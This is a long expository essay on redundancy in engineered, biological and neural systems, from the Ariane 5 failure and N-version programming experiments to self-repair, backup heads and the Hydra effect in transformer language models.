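The standard example is flight V88, the first launch of the European Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement. They ran in parallel with identical hardware and software, and the main computer would switch to the standby unit if the active one failed. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the standby unit shut down about 37 seconds into the launch, and the active unit shut down one data cycle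 (72 milliseconds) later for the same reason.

Both units had tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. The number was related to horizontal velocity. The units had inherited their software from the older Ariane 4, and horizontal velocity was much higher on the new rocket's path. The engineers had found seven variables that might cause this error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed those values could not grow too large.

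The calculation had no use after lift-off, but it continued for about 40 seconds of flight because this had once let Ariane 4 crews restart an interrupted countdown quickly. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any software error. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

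The board blamed a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching to a backup is a sensible response to a broken part, but both of the rocket's units were working and the fault was in their design. Copying protects a computation from damage to the machines that carry it out, but not from a mistake in the algorithm. The two units failed on the same input, in the same way and at almost the same moment, as one would expect if they were copies in the strict sense.

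### Twenty-seven programs for one job

One remedy is design diversity, which means building the redundant parts to different designs. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced in 1977, separate teams write programs from one specification without consulting each other. The programs run on the same inputs, and a voter picks the majority answer. The flap and slat controls of the Airbus A310 used two such programs, which disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways used a pair to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red when their outputs differed.

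The expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in 100 million. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted that the failures would be independent, because people who solve a hard problem separately often make the same mistakes.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. It tests fifteen conditions, such as whether a group of radar points fits inside a circle of a given size, and combines the results using rules in the specification. The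 specification described what to compute but let the students choose the methods, and they were told not to discuss the project with each other.

Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same errors from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a separate reference program that had already passed several million tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results was wrong. They estimated that the million tests represented about twenty years of operation.

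Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. The worst failed 9,656 tests and passed 99.03 per cent. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the tests.

| Programs that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some coincidences would occur even if the programs failed independently, so Knight and Leveson calculated how many to expect. Let p_1 to p_27 be the programs' individual failure rates. Under independence, the probability that no program fails on a given test is

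P_0 = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_27)

The probability that exactly one fails is

P_1 = P_0 × [p_1/(1 − p_1) + p_2/(1 − p_2) + … + p_27/(1 − p_27)]

and the probability that more than one fails is P_more = 1 − P_0 − P_1. Over n tests, the number K with more than one failure should then be close to nP_more. The usual measure of the gap between them is

z = (K − nP_more) / √(nP_more(1 − P_more))

With the observed failure rates, independence predicts about 127 coincidences (nP_more), and roughly ten times as many occurred. The value of z was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject the independence model at the 99 per cent level, and Knight and Leveson rejected it.

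Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Version 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared about two, but they shared 325. Version 7, also from Virginia, failed on 71 tests, and two of the Irvine programs failed on all 71. The shared failures therefore did not come from students at one university having the same teacher or habits.

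Some of the failures came from ordinary slips. One student did not give a function a value on one of its branches, which caused 607 failures, and another typed the wrong index in a list of coordinates, which caused 1,297. The errors that several programs shared tended to be conceptual. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the specification required. When testing whether three points lie on a line, more than one student remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees.

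Programs that shared an error did not always fail on the same tests. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that contained it, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight tests. The forgotten angle caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed whenever the second did. The same misconception had different effects because the surrounding algorithms were different. Conversely, Knight and Leveson later found that many of the coincident failures came from errors that looked unrelated and lay in different parts of the programs. One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for any method.

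At one level of description, these 27 programs were copies, all implementing one algorithm. The application needs only the launch decision, but the specification also required every program to compute the same 240 intermediate values and combine them by the same rules. Below that level, the students chose their own ways to decide whether points fit in a circle or lie on a line, so the geometry routines used many different procedures.

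### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several of his former students objected. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The main complaint was that the experiment had not tested real N-version programming, which its advocates described as a rigorous process with rules for isolating teams and documenting their work. The critics called the participants classroom programmers and the process casual, and conjectured that a proper process would have removed most of the faults. They also argued that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that experiments at Avizienis's university, UCLA, had produced different results.

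Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as Avizienis's own publications defined it. Programs had to pass the 200 tests to enter the experiment, and the students had already tested them themselves. The average failure rate of 0.0007 compared well with every UCLA experiment that had published one. One of those had a rate of 0.27, though Knight and Leveson acknowledged that its test inputs may have been chosen for difficulty. They found no sign that the UCLA studies had tested whether failures were independent. One study counted identical faults, but that doesn't establish independence, because different faults can also defeat a vote by making programs fail on the same input.

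A NASA study is the best evidence in this exchange. It used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics was among its researchers. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. A stricter process may still make failures somewhat less correlated, but nobody had shown this in a controlled comparison when the reply appeared. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their own result concerned one small program written by students, and they did not claim that N-version programming doesn't work.

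Their figures in fact show that diversity greatly reduced failures, but by much less than the theory predicted. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a group of three with a majority vote failed on about 40. Given the individual rates, a group of three would have failed on about 1 in a million if failures had been independent.

The dispute bears on the question of copies mainly because the rival method limited how diverse the programs could be. In a later UCLA experiment, six teams wrote flight-control software in six programming languages, working from a 64-page specification that fixed the algorithms for the basic operations. The specification also required every program to output certain intermediate values, so that the system could compare them during a run and repair a faulty program by giving it the others' internal state. This works only if all the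 programs keep the same state variables. When one team added a variable of its own, which the system could neither check nor repair, the experimenters proposed a rule against "underground variables".

Knight and Leveson concluded that the six designs were practically identical. They had an interest in saying so, but the requirement supports their conclusion. By the working criterion, the six programs are copies at the level of those shared variables, whatever language they use. In any redundant system, the more closely the parts can check and repair each other's internal values, the more alike their procedures have to be, and the more likely one misconception is to affect them all.

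### Degeneracy

Biologists use the word degeneracy for structurally different parts that can perform the same function. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, adds that such parts act alike under some conditions and differently under others. In one of his examples, cells break down glucose through two pathways, glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway, which can replace each other if necessary but have different overall effects. In another, the yeast proteins in the adhesin family usually have separate roles in development but can take over from each other when the cell changes how much of each it makes.

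Whitacre and Bender (2010), in *Networked buffering*, distinguish degeneracy from duplication. They call two parts purely redundant if they have identical functions in every context, and functionally redundant if they share a single function but become active in different circumstances. Degenerate parts each have several functions and share only some of them. The two Ariane units were purely redundant, so the fault that stopped one also stopped the other. Degenerate parts have different weaknesses, so a single shock is less likely to disable them all.

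The genetic code is the most familiar case of degeneracy. Cells build proteins from twenty amino acids, and each three-letter word of RNA, or codon, either specifies one of these or marks the end of the protein. The four letters form 64 codons, 61 of which specify amino acids, so most amino acids have several codons. UUA and CUU both specify leucine, for example, and replacing one with the other leaves the protein's sequence unchanged. But the same mutation can affect them differently. If the middle letter changes to C, UUA becomes UCA, which specifies serine, while CUU becomes CCU, which specifies proline. A cell nevertheless reads every codon with the same machinery and by the same table, so the degeneracy exists within a single procedure.

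Hearing provides a neural example. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier than the right, and it is louder there because the head blocks part of the sound on its way to the right ear. The brain uses both differences to judge direction, and different groups of cells in the brainstem process them. Timing works best for low-pitched sounds, while loudness works best for high-pitched ones because the head blocks short sound waves but long ones bend around it. A hand clap contains both high and low pitches, so either cue would locate it, but the brain has to rely on timing to locate a low hum.

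One of these pathways compares arrival times and the other compares intensities, so they are not copies. Each on its own fits the definition of a heuristic. Whether the listener has a unified algorithm for direction depends on what the brain does when both cues are present. If it weights each cue by how reliable it is for that kind of sound, it resembles the ship's officer who combines three estimates of position by a fixed rule. It is closer to the family with the milk if the stronger signal alone determines the answer.

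Degenerate parts can also compensate for each other indirectly. Suppose a restaurant employs Ana, who can cook or wait at tables, and Ben, who can wait at tables or work the till. If a queue forms at the till while the kitchen is quiet, Ana can take over Ben's tables so that he can work the till, even though she cannot work it herself. Whitacre and Bender call this networked buffering, and in a large system there can be many long chains of reassignment. If every employee had an exact double instead, spare cooks could help at the till only if they already knew how to work it.

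Whitacre and Bender tested the idea in a simulation in which each protein could bind to two kinds of target. In one version, any two proteins shared both targets or neither; in the other, they shared at most one. Both versions had the same total capacity, but the one with partial overlap coped better with environmental changes and gene loss, and its advantage grew with the size of the system. The model is abstract and assumes, for instance, that the effects of different proteins add up. It therefore shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how much of the robustness of real cells it explains.

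If something like this happened in a neural network, ablating one component would lead to small adjustments in many others, and the output would partly recover even without a backup copy of the component. Recovery after damage is therefore weak evidence that the network contains copies.

Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally brought degeneracy to wide attention in biology with a 2001 review. According to Whitacre, they argued that parts with several overlapping functions are typical of evolved systems and absent from planned ones. Human planners usually give each part one job and remove any interaction the job doesn't require, because this makes cause and effect easier to trace. When they want robustness, they add spare parts. Nobody assigns the components of a trained neural network their jobs in advance, so one might expect its redundancy to look more like degeneracy than like a rack of identical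 computers.

### Where the engineering analogy is weak

In the engineered cases, the redundancy was intentional and a document specified what the parts should do. The Ariane board knew that the two units had the same software because the design called for it, and the board could read the code. Knight and Leveson had a specification that defined every result and a reference program that defined a failure. The students' programs differed in many ways, but all were written to do the same job. A researcher who finds two attention heads with similar effects has no such document, so both the claim that the heads are copies and the description of their shared job are hypotheses.

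Von Neumann started with a correct design and added redundancy to it, whereas a researcher studying a trained network starts with the redundancy and has to ask whether it came from a single design.

Engineers install copies of a part mainly because parts wear out or break at random. The components of a neural network running on a working computer do not, so that reason does not apply to them. This leaves open whether training creates some other reason for copies.

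The parts also combine differently. A fault-tolerant computer contains a dedicated voter that compares answers and discards the odd one out. Transformer components instead add their outputs to the residual stream. Suppose three copies each add 2 to the score of the right token, while the best wrong token has a score of 3. If an experimenter ablates one copy, the right token's score falls from 6 to 4. The model still picks the right token because adding the copies' outputs gave it a margin of safety, but nothing has discarded an error or restored the lost 2 points.

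Von Neumann was cautious about extending his scheme to systems that nobody designed. He estimated that a human nervous system that used multiplexing and made a serious error only once in 10,000 years would need bundles of more than 20,000 lines, which he thought not unreasonable in size. He also saw a resemblance between his bundles and nerve fibres, but he thought the scheme followed "too slavishly a fixed plan of construction" to be a good model of the brain. Nerves seem to carry quantities in the rate of their pulses rather than as digital yes-or-no signals, and the brain appears to need far fewer successive steps than a computer for problems of similar difficulty.

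## Whether training gives a network reason to keep copies

Engineers keep spares because parts break at random, which does not happen inside a trained network. McGrath and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own finding that later layers make up for an ablated one. Such an ablation never happens when the model is in use, so they write that the ability to recover from it "appears to be a waste of parameters".

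If the objection is right, redundancy is stronger evidence that a network is a bundle of heuristics. Training that never rewards copies should seldom produce them, so redundant pathways would more often be different heuristics that happen to cover the same inputs. But if training rewards copies, or at least does nothing to remove them, a network with a unified algorithm should be redundant too.

Dropout may give a network reason to keep copies. This training technique switches off randomly chosen parts at each step so that the network can't depend on any one of them. The researchers who found backup heads in GPT-2 small suggested it as the cause. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still repaired itself, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although it may have contributed in GPT-2. They conjecture a "natural dropout" instead, in which a training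 step that improves one part of a network occasionally breaks another, and a network with a spare loses less. Researchers could test this by checking whether components break from time to time in saved versions of a model from different points in its training.

### Programs that survive a misreading

The most developed theoretical reason to expect built-in error correction comes from the mathematician Daniel Murfet's *Simple versus Short* (2024). It concerns Bayesian learning, in which a learner starts with a probability for every possible setting of the parameters and revises these probabilities as examples arrive. Many people in machine learning believe that the revised probabilities, called the posterior, favour short programs. Murfet argues that the posterior can also favour programs that tolerate errors.

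His example uses a universal Turing machine, which reads the code of any program from a tape and runs it. Each time the machine reads a symbol of the code, it may misread it, and the parameters to be learned are the probabilities of the various misreadings. An ordinary program is the point in parameter space where all these probabilities are zero. At nearby points, the machine runs the same program but occasionally misreads its code.

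Suppose the code has a 0 at some position, and the machine reads it as a 1 with probability ε. The loss, which measures how badly the program predicts the examples, is zero when ε is zero. For small ε it is a series

loss = h₁ε + h₂ε² + h₃ε³ + …

The first coefficient is always zero, because the loss behaves like the square of the probability of a wrong output. If one misreading is enough to spoil the output, that probability is proportional to ε and the loss starts at ε². If the program can recover from any single misreading, a wrong output takes at least two, so its probability is proportional to ε² and the loss starts at ε⁴. Murfet's original proof guaranteed only that the loss in this second case starts at ε³ or later. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) proved the stronger result that if a program can recover from C misreadings, the loss starts at ε to the power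 2(C + 1) or later.

A higher starting power matters because the posterior spreads over every setting that predicts well, so a program gets more probability if the settings around it also predict well. After 10,000 examples, the posterior keeps settings whose loss is up to roughly 1/10,000. If a program fails whenever the machine misreads the symbol, the probability of a misread, ε, can be at most 0.01. If the machine instead runs the program three times and takes a majority vote, the output is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, so ε can be as high as 0.059. After a million examples the limits are 0.001 and 0.018, so the error-corrected program's limit is about eighteen times higher, up from about six times.

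The learning coefficient, λ, puts this difference into one number. The share of settings with a loss below a small tolerance δ shrinks roughly like δ^λ. After n examples, the posterior ranks solutions approximately by

n × loss + λ log n

where lower is better. A symbol that the program never uses adds nothing to λ, and an ordinary symbol adds at most 1/2. If the program can recover from one misreading of any symbol, each adds at most 1/4. Two codes of the same length that fit the examples equally well can therefore end up with different probabilities.

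### From Turing machines to transformers

The vote needs its own code, which the machine can also misread. If the bounds on λ were exact, a voter ten symbols long would add 5 to λ and subtract 1/4 for each symbol it protected, so it would lower λ overall only for programs of more than twenty symbols. Murfet and Troiani prove their bound for a chosen set of permitted errors. They say that majority voting may help when the voter is safe from error, but make no claim about the case where any symbol may go wrong. A misreading at the last step can always spoil the answer, since no later step can correct it.

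A second difficulty is more serious for backup heads. Murfet's machine stores the code once and reads it three times, with a fresh chance of error each time. A transformer can't do this within one pass because each layer has its own weights, so repeating a step in a later layer takes a second set of weights. The closer analogy is a code that stores three separate copies of the symbol, each with its own error probability.

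If the voter is perfect and every error probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, about 0.2 per cent of the combinations for three copies predict well enough after 10,000 examples, because at least two of the three probabilities have to be small. The share is 1 per cent for a single copy read once and 6 per cent for a single copy read three times. The posterior would then put more weight on a program with one copy and two unused symbols than on a program that stores three copies and takes a vote. Murfet's argument supports reusing a stored instruction rather than storing it again.

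Where components add their outputs, as in a transformer, the theory predicts no preference between one component and several copies. For example, if three weights have to sum to 6, the settings (6, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2) lie on the same plane of perfect solutions, and λ is 1/2 at both.

A program can also tolerate errors without any copies. Murfet and Troiani analyse a small Turing machine that decides whether a string of letters contains an A. They list 30 possible misreadings of its code. For 24 of them, making the error once never changes the answer on any of six test strings. Some of the misread symbols cover situations that do not arise, and others control what the machine does after it has accepted the string, when its answer can no longer change. Likewise, a network component that can be ablated without harm may have no backup, and may not matter for the test inputs.

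Murfet says it is not known whether neural network training favours error correction, or how Bayesian learning relates to it. He mentions backup heads only as a good candidate. A reader of the post suggested that the errors in a real network might come from superposition. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, and the features interfere with one another. On this reader's account, a large network runs many short programs at once, and each has to keep correcting the errors the others introduce into its data. That would answer the objection about waste, since the interference happens in ordinary use. But many short programs are closer to a bundle of heuristics than to a unified algorithm, so error correction of this kind would not support the reply from engineering.

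In the post, Murfet warned against assuming a general link between description length and the simplicity that Bayesian learning favours in neural networks. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, including Murfet, later supplied one in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), proving that a sender who uses a model to compress n examples can come within about λ log n of the shortest possible message. They then rounded the weights of the Pythia language models to coarser and coarser grids until the loss had risen by 0.5, and compared the number of grid values still needed with an estimate of λ. The two were almost linearly related for much of training (R² = 0.98), in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

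This is good evidence that λ measures a real property of language models, which is how roughly their weights can be stored without much harm. The experiments do not test whether training favors error correction or copies. λ also rose during training, so training does not simply push it down. This is consistent with the formula, in which a lower loss can outweigh a higher λ. Urdshals and colleagues caution that their estimates are sensitive to the settings of the estimation method and probably differ from the true values.

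### A penalty on large weights

Weight decay, a standard part of training, pulls every weight towards zero at each step. This is much like adding the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so among solutions that fit equally well, training favours the one with the smallest sum. Whether that solution contains copies depends on how many weights a signal passes through.

Take a pathway made of L weights in a row, which together multiply a signal by c. For a fixed product, the sum of squares is smallest when all the weights are equal, so each is c^(1/L) and the chain costs L c^(2/L). Now replace the chain with n equal copies side by side that add their outputs. Each copy has to multiply the signal only by c/n, and the total cost is

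n × L × (c/n)^(2/L) = L c^(2/L) n^(1 − 2/L)

The exponent of n is negative when L is 1, zero when L is 2 and positive for anything longer. With c = 8 the costs are:

| Weights in the chain | One chain | Two copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 32 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 15.1 | 24 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 16 | 32 |

If training penalizes the sum of squared weights, splitting a single weight into two equal copies lowers the penalty, because one large number adds more to it than several smaller numbers with the same total. When three weights are multiplied in a row, halving their product makes each weight only about a fifth smaller, so keeping two copies of the chain raises the penalty.

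In a transformer, the effect of duplication on the weight penalty depends on what is duplicated. When several earlier components already hold the same signal, a later one reads each of them through a single weight, and the penalty is lowest if it reads from all of them. Duplicating a neuron leaves the penalty unchanged, because a neuron is a chain of only two sets of weights, one that reads from the residual stream and one that writes back to it. Duplicating a longer computation across several layers increases the penalty, as does duplicating an attention head. The weights that determine what the head copies can shrink as the number of heads grows, but those that determine which positions it copies from can't, since shrinking them would change the choice of positions. Each copy therefore adds the full penalty on these weights.

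Weight decay therefore gives only limited support to the reply from engineering, and none where the redundant parts are whole heads. It doesn't support the other side either. The sum of squared weights is the same whether two parallel chains of equal length carry out one procedure or two, so weight decay penalizes overlapping heuristics as much as copies.

The calculation also ignores the non-linear steps between layers and the rescaling that lets a transformer shrink some of its weights without changing its output. It is best taken as a guide to the direction of the effect.

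### Copies that average out noise

Averaging ten weighings of a parcel gives a more accurate result than weighing it once, provided the errors are independent. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found signs of the same effect in networks that classify images. They trained networks with very wide final hidden layers, silenced all but a random subset of the neurons in that layer, and measured accuracy without retraining.

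A large enough random selection of a layer's neurons did about as well as a complete network of the same width. The threshold was about 50 of 512 neurons for handwritten digits, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100 (a version with a hundred categories). A selection above the threshold classified nearly all the training images correctly, and a linear map could reconstruct the whole layer's activity from it almost perfectly. The reconstruction errors looked like independent random noise. As the selections grew, the gap between their error on new images and its limit shrank in proportion to one over the square root of their size, as the error of an average does.

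Doimo and colleagues call a selection of this kind a clone. They counted about ten clones in the digit network and about five in each of the two CIFAR networks. They argue that extra neurons first learn new features of the images and, beyond the threshold, repeat features already present, which improves the network's predictions by averaging. Such copies would help on every input.

However, clones appeared only in networks trained with weight decay until they made no errors on their training images. The weight decay requirement fits the calculation for chains of one weight, since each neuron in the last layer feeds the output through a single weight, and the penalty spreads the output's dependence over all the neurons that carry the same information. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the widest network still misclassified about 8 per cent of its training images, and a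 selection of 4,096 of its 8,192 neurons could not reproduce the rest. Language models also get some next words in their training text wrong, and often more than one continuation is reasonable, so the result may not carry over to them.

The clones are also not copies in the relevant sense, because they all read from the same earlier layers. The network repeats the result of a computation but performs most of the steps that produce it only once.

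The kind of redundancy can also depend on the variance of a network's random starting weights, even when the task and architecture stay the same. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Frivolous Units*, distinguish prunable units, which can be removed without much change to the output, from redundant units, whose activity is a weighted sum of the activity of others. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in width and in the variance of their starting weights. Wider networks gained mostly prunable units when the variance was low and mostly redundant units when it was high. Accuracy held up as the networks grew wider in both cases.

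Casper and colleagues also show that a copy need not be a backup. Suppose a neuron sends its signal to the output through a weight of 2, and a wider network replaces it with two neurons that have identical activity and outgoing weights of 11 and −9. The total is still 2, but removing one neuron leaves a weight of −9 or 11. Weight decay would push such a pair towards 1 and 1, where removing one neuron loses only half the signal. How well a copy works as a backup therefore depends on how later parts of the network combine it with the original.

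### Damaged inputs

Networks seldom lose a layer, but they often receive damaged text, with misspellings, missing words and scanning errors. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studies how networks handle such damage. It uses two small transformers, with attention heads but no MLP blocks, trained to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 or 46, 47, 49, 52. Every training sequence was clean. In the tests, Garg and Beck blanked out between 10 and 90 per cent of the numbers, or replaced them with wrong ones, and had the models predict the next number in the original sequence.

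The models often still gave the right answer. The larger one, with ten layers, stayed above 50 per cent accuracy until about 40 per cent of the sequence was corrupt. Garg and Beck then trained it further on sequences in which half the numbers were corrupt. Afterwards it stayed above 50 per cent accuracy with up to 90 per cent of the sequence corrupt, and its accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed (99.7 per cent against 99.9). But a model given extra training on sequences with 90 per cent corruption got only 60 per cent of clean sequences right.

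The result weakens the assumption, behind the objection about waste, that a network would be robust to a disturbance only if training had rewarded that robustness. These models were trained without corrupt sequences, yet they already tolerated many of them. A likely reason is that the sequences are themselves redundant. A few intact numbers are often enough to determine the rule, so a model that works out the rule from the whole sequence can do without some of the numbers, using one procedure and no copies of it. A model that relied only on the last two numbers would fail if either was wrong.

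Garg and Beck's measurements fit this explanation in one respect, though they did not test it directly. They replaced the damaged run's internal values with those from the clean run, one position at a time, to see which replacements affected the answer. In the first layer, the corrupt positions mattered about twenty times as much as the others. After three or four layers the other positions mattered more, and by the last layers nearly all the effect came from the position that makes the prediction. The same broad shift appeared in pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. So the model seems to gather evidence from across the sequence over successive layers.

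Garg and Beck also ablated attention heads in the ten-layer model. Removing all eight heads of one layer left accuracy close to its previous level on average, although an average over layers could hide one that the model needs. They treat recovery from bad input as related to recovery after ablation but distinct from it. Their further training shows that a network can become much more robust when training includes the disturbance. They measured how smoothly the output responded to corruption, not the number of pathways, so this result doesn't show whether the network became more robust by adding pathways.

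### How far redundancy should change an opinion

Bayes' rule turns the dispute over waste into a question about two probabilities. Suppose someone thinks a network is equally likely to be a bundle of heuristics or a unified algorithm, and then learns that it is redundant. Let b be the probability that a bundle would be redundant, and u the probability that a unified algorithm would be. The probability of a bundle is then

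b / (b + u)

We can set b at 0.9, since heuristics that each work on many inputs are bound to overlap. Someone who accepts the objection about waste might put u at 0.3, and the probability of a bundle then rises from 50 to 75 per cent. It rises only to 53 per cent if u is 0.8, a value someone might choose if they think training often leaves copies in place.

Nobody has measured either figure, but 0.3 looks too low. The theories and experiments above suggest that training often penalizes spare parameters very little, contrary to the objection about waste. Unused parameters add nothing to λ, weight decay neither favors nor discourages duplicate neurons, and wide image classifiers fill their last layer with repeated features. Redundancy can therefore survive training even if nothing strongly favors it. The case is weaker for attention heads, which provide much of the evidence for backups, because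 weight decay does discourage duplicate heads.

Finding redundancy in more networks does not settle the matter either. With b at 0.9 and u at 0.8, ten independent findings would raise the probability of a bundle to 76 per cent. But findings from networks that share an architecture, a training method and much of their training text are not independent, just as the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students were not.

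## What self-repair in language models consists of

Most of the evidence that language models are redundant comes from self-repair, the recovery of a model's output after an ablation. Some of this recovery comes from attention heads that take over the ablated head's job. The rest comes from components that were already suppressing the answer and now suppress it less, and from the final rescaling step. Only the heads that take over could be copies or rival procedures, so the amount of recovery is weak evidence of how many procedures a network has.

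### Name movers and their backups

Researchers first noticed self-repair in the name task, where GPT-2 small has to work out that Tom gave the book to Anna. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained the model's behaviour with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that Tom occurs twice, and S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the last position in the text. Name-mover heads then attend to the other name (give its position a large weight when gathering information) and copy it into the output.

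Three attention heads, called name movers, do most of the copying. When Wang and colleagues ablated them, other heads in the last three layers increased their support for the right name. The researchers called these heads backup name movers and listed eight. They also said their explanation had gaps.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* gives a fuller account of what happens when the three name movers are removed. It measures the margin (the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one) and each head group's direct contribution to it.

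| | Intact model | Without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The model lost a contribution of 2.52, but its margin fell by only 0.28. (MLP blocks and other parts also contribute to the margin, so the columns don't add up to it.) The backups, which gave the phenomenon its name, made up 1.11 of the loss, less than half of the recovery. The other heads made up slightly more, 1.17, by going from opposing the right name to supporting it. That group includes the negative name movers, which lower the score of the name that the name movers promote, and do so less when the name movers are gone.

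Ablating the backup heads alone reduced the margin by 0.30, about as much as ablating the name movers alone, but ablating all eleven heads reduced it by 1.30. Each group can therefore compensate for much of the loss of the other. With all eleven ablated, the model still chose the right name in 71 per cent of prompts.

This redundancy seems to extend only to the last step. Ablating the S-inhibition heads lowered the score by 1.31, and ablating the induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, lowered it by 1.34. The name movers and the backups both rely on these earlier heads, so they are not separate pathways from input to output. Like the clones in wide image classifiers, they share the earlier steps of a computation and repeat its end.

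### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a larger model and on a different task. They tested a 7-billion-weight language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the leading token's logit, and the total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer.

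The total effect should usually be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use its output. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller in most layers. In one example, when they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

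McGrath et al. also found that late MLP blocks often lower the leading token's logit, and lower it less when an ablation has already reduced it. The 70 per cent recovery they report at middle layers includes both this change and the Hydra effect. After ablations in early layers, most of the response came from attention, but at layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from the MLP blocks, so an ablation at that depth tells us very little about backups.

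The experiment ablated whole layers, so it couldn't show whether layer 20 repeats what layer 18 does. McGrath and colleagues point out that the later layer might replace only the ablated layer's support for the answer, or also the information that other parts of the model would have taken from it. Distinguishing these possibilities would require ablating several layers at once.

### Single heads on ordinary text

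Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head at a time and used general text instead of a single task. Their models included GPT-2, Llama-7B and several sizes of Pythia, and for the smaller ones they used a million tokens. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

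Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it was close to zero, and sometimes it was so large that the model did better without the head. This variation doesn't fit the idea that a backup component takes over a fixed share of the work. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model, but they came to suspect that much of it is a by-product of other mechanisms, or of giving a network internal values that no real text would produce.

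### Recovery through rescaling

Part of the recovery involves no response by any component. Before a transformer turns its final stream into logits, it divides the stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's overall size. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller factor, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda show that, if no other component changes its output,

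Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. More than half of the drop is offset, even though the remaining components behave exactly as before.

This is easy to see in Pythia models because the attention heads and MLP block in each layer run in parallel. No component comes after the last layer's heads, so only rescaling can make up for ablating one of them. Rushing and Nanda found recovery there too. They studied one such head in their smallest Pythia model, on the 2 per cent of tokens where it contributed most. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 for 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and for all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Across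 many layers and models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, but they advise treating this figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

Rescaling multiplies every token's logit by almost the same factor, so it can't move the right answer from second place to first. It is therefore neither a copy of the ablated head nor another way of performing its function. In the example above, it added 0.30 to a logit of 15, but the same 2 per cent would add only 0.05 to a margin of 2.57 between two names. Studies that track a single logit will therefore find more self-repair of this kind than studies that compare two candidates.

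### Recovery through weaker suppression

Suppose one head adds 1 to the correct token's logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net effect of 0.3. If an experimenter ablates the head, the later component has nothing to respond to and subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3. By the usual definition, the network has repaired 70 per cent of the damage. But no other part has taken over the head's function, and the final logit is the same as if neither component existed.

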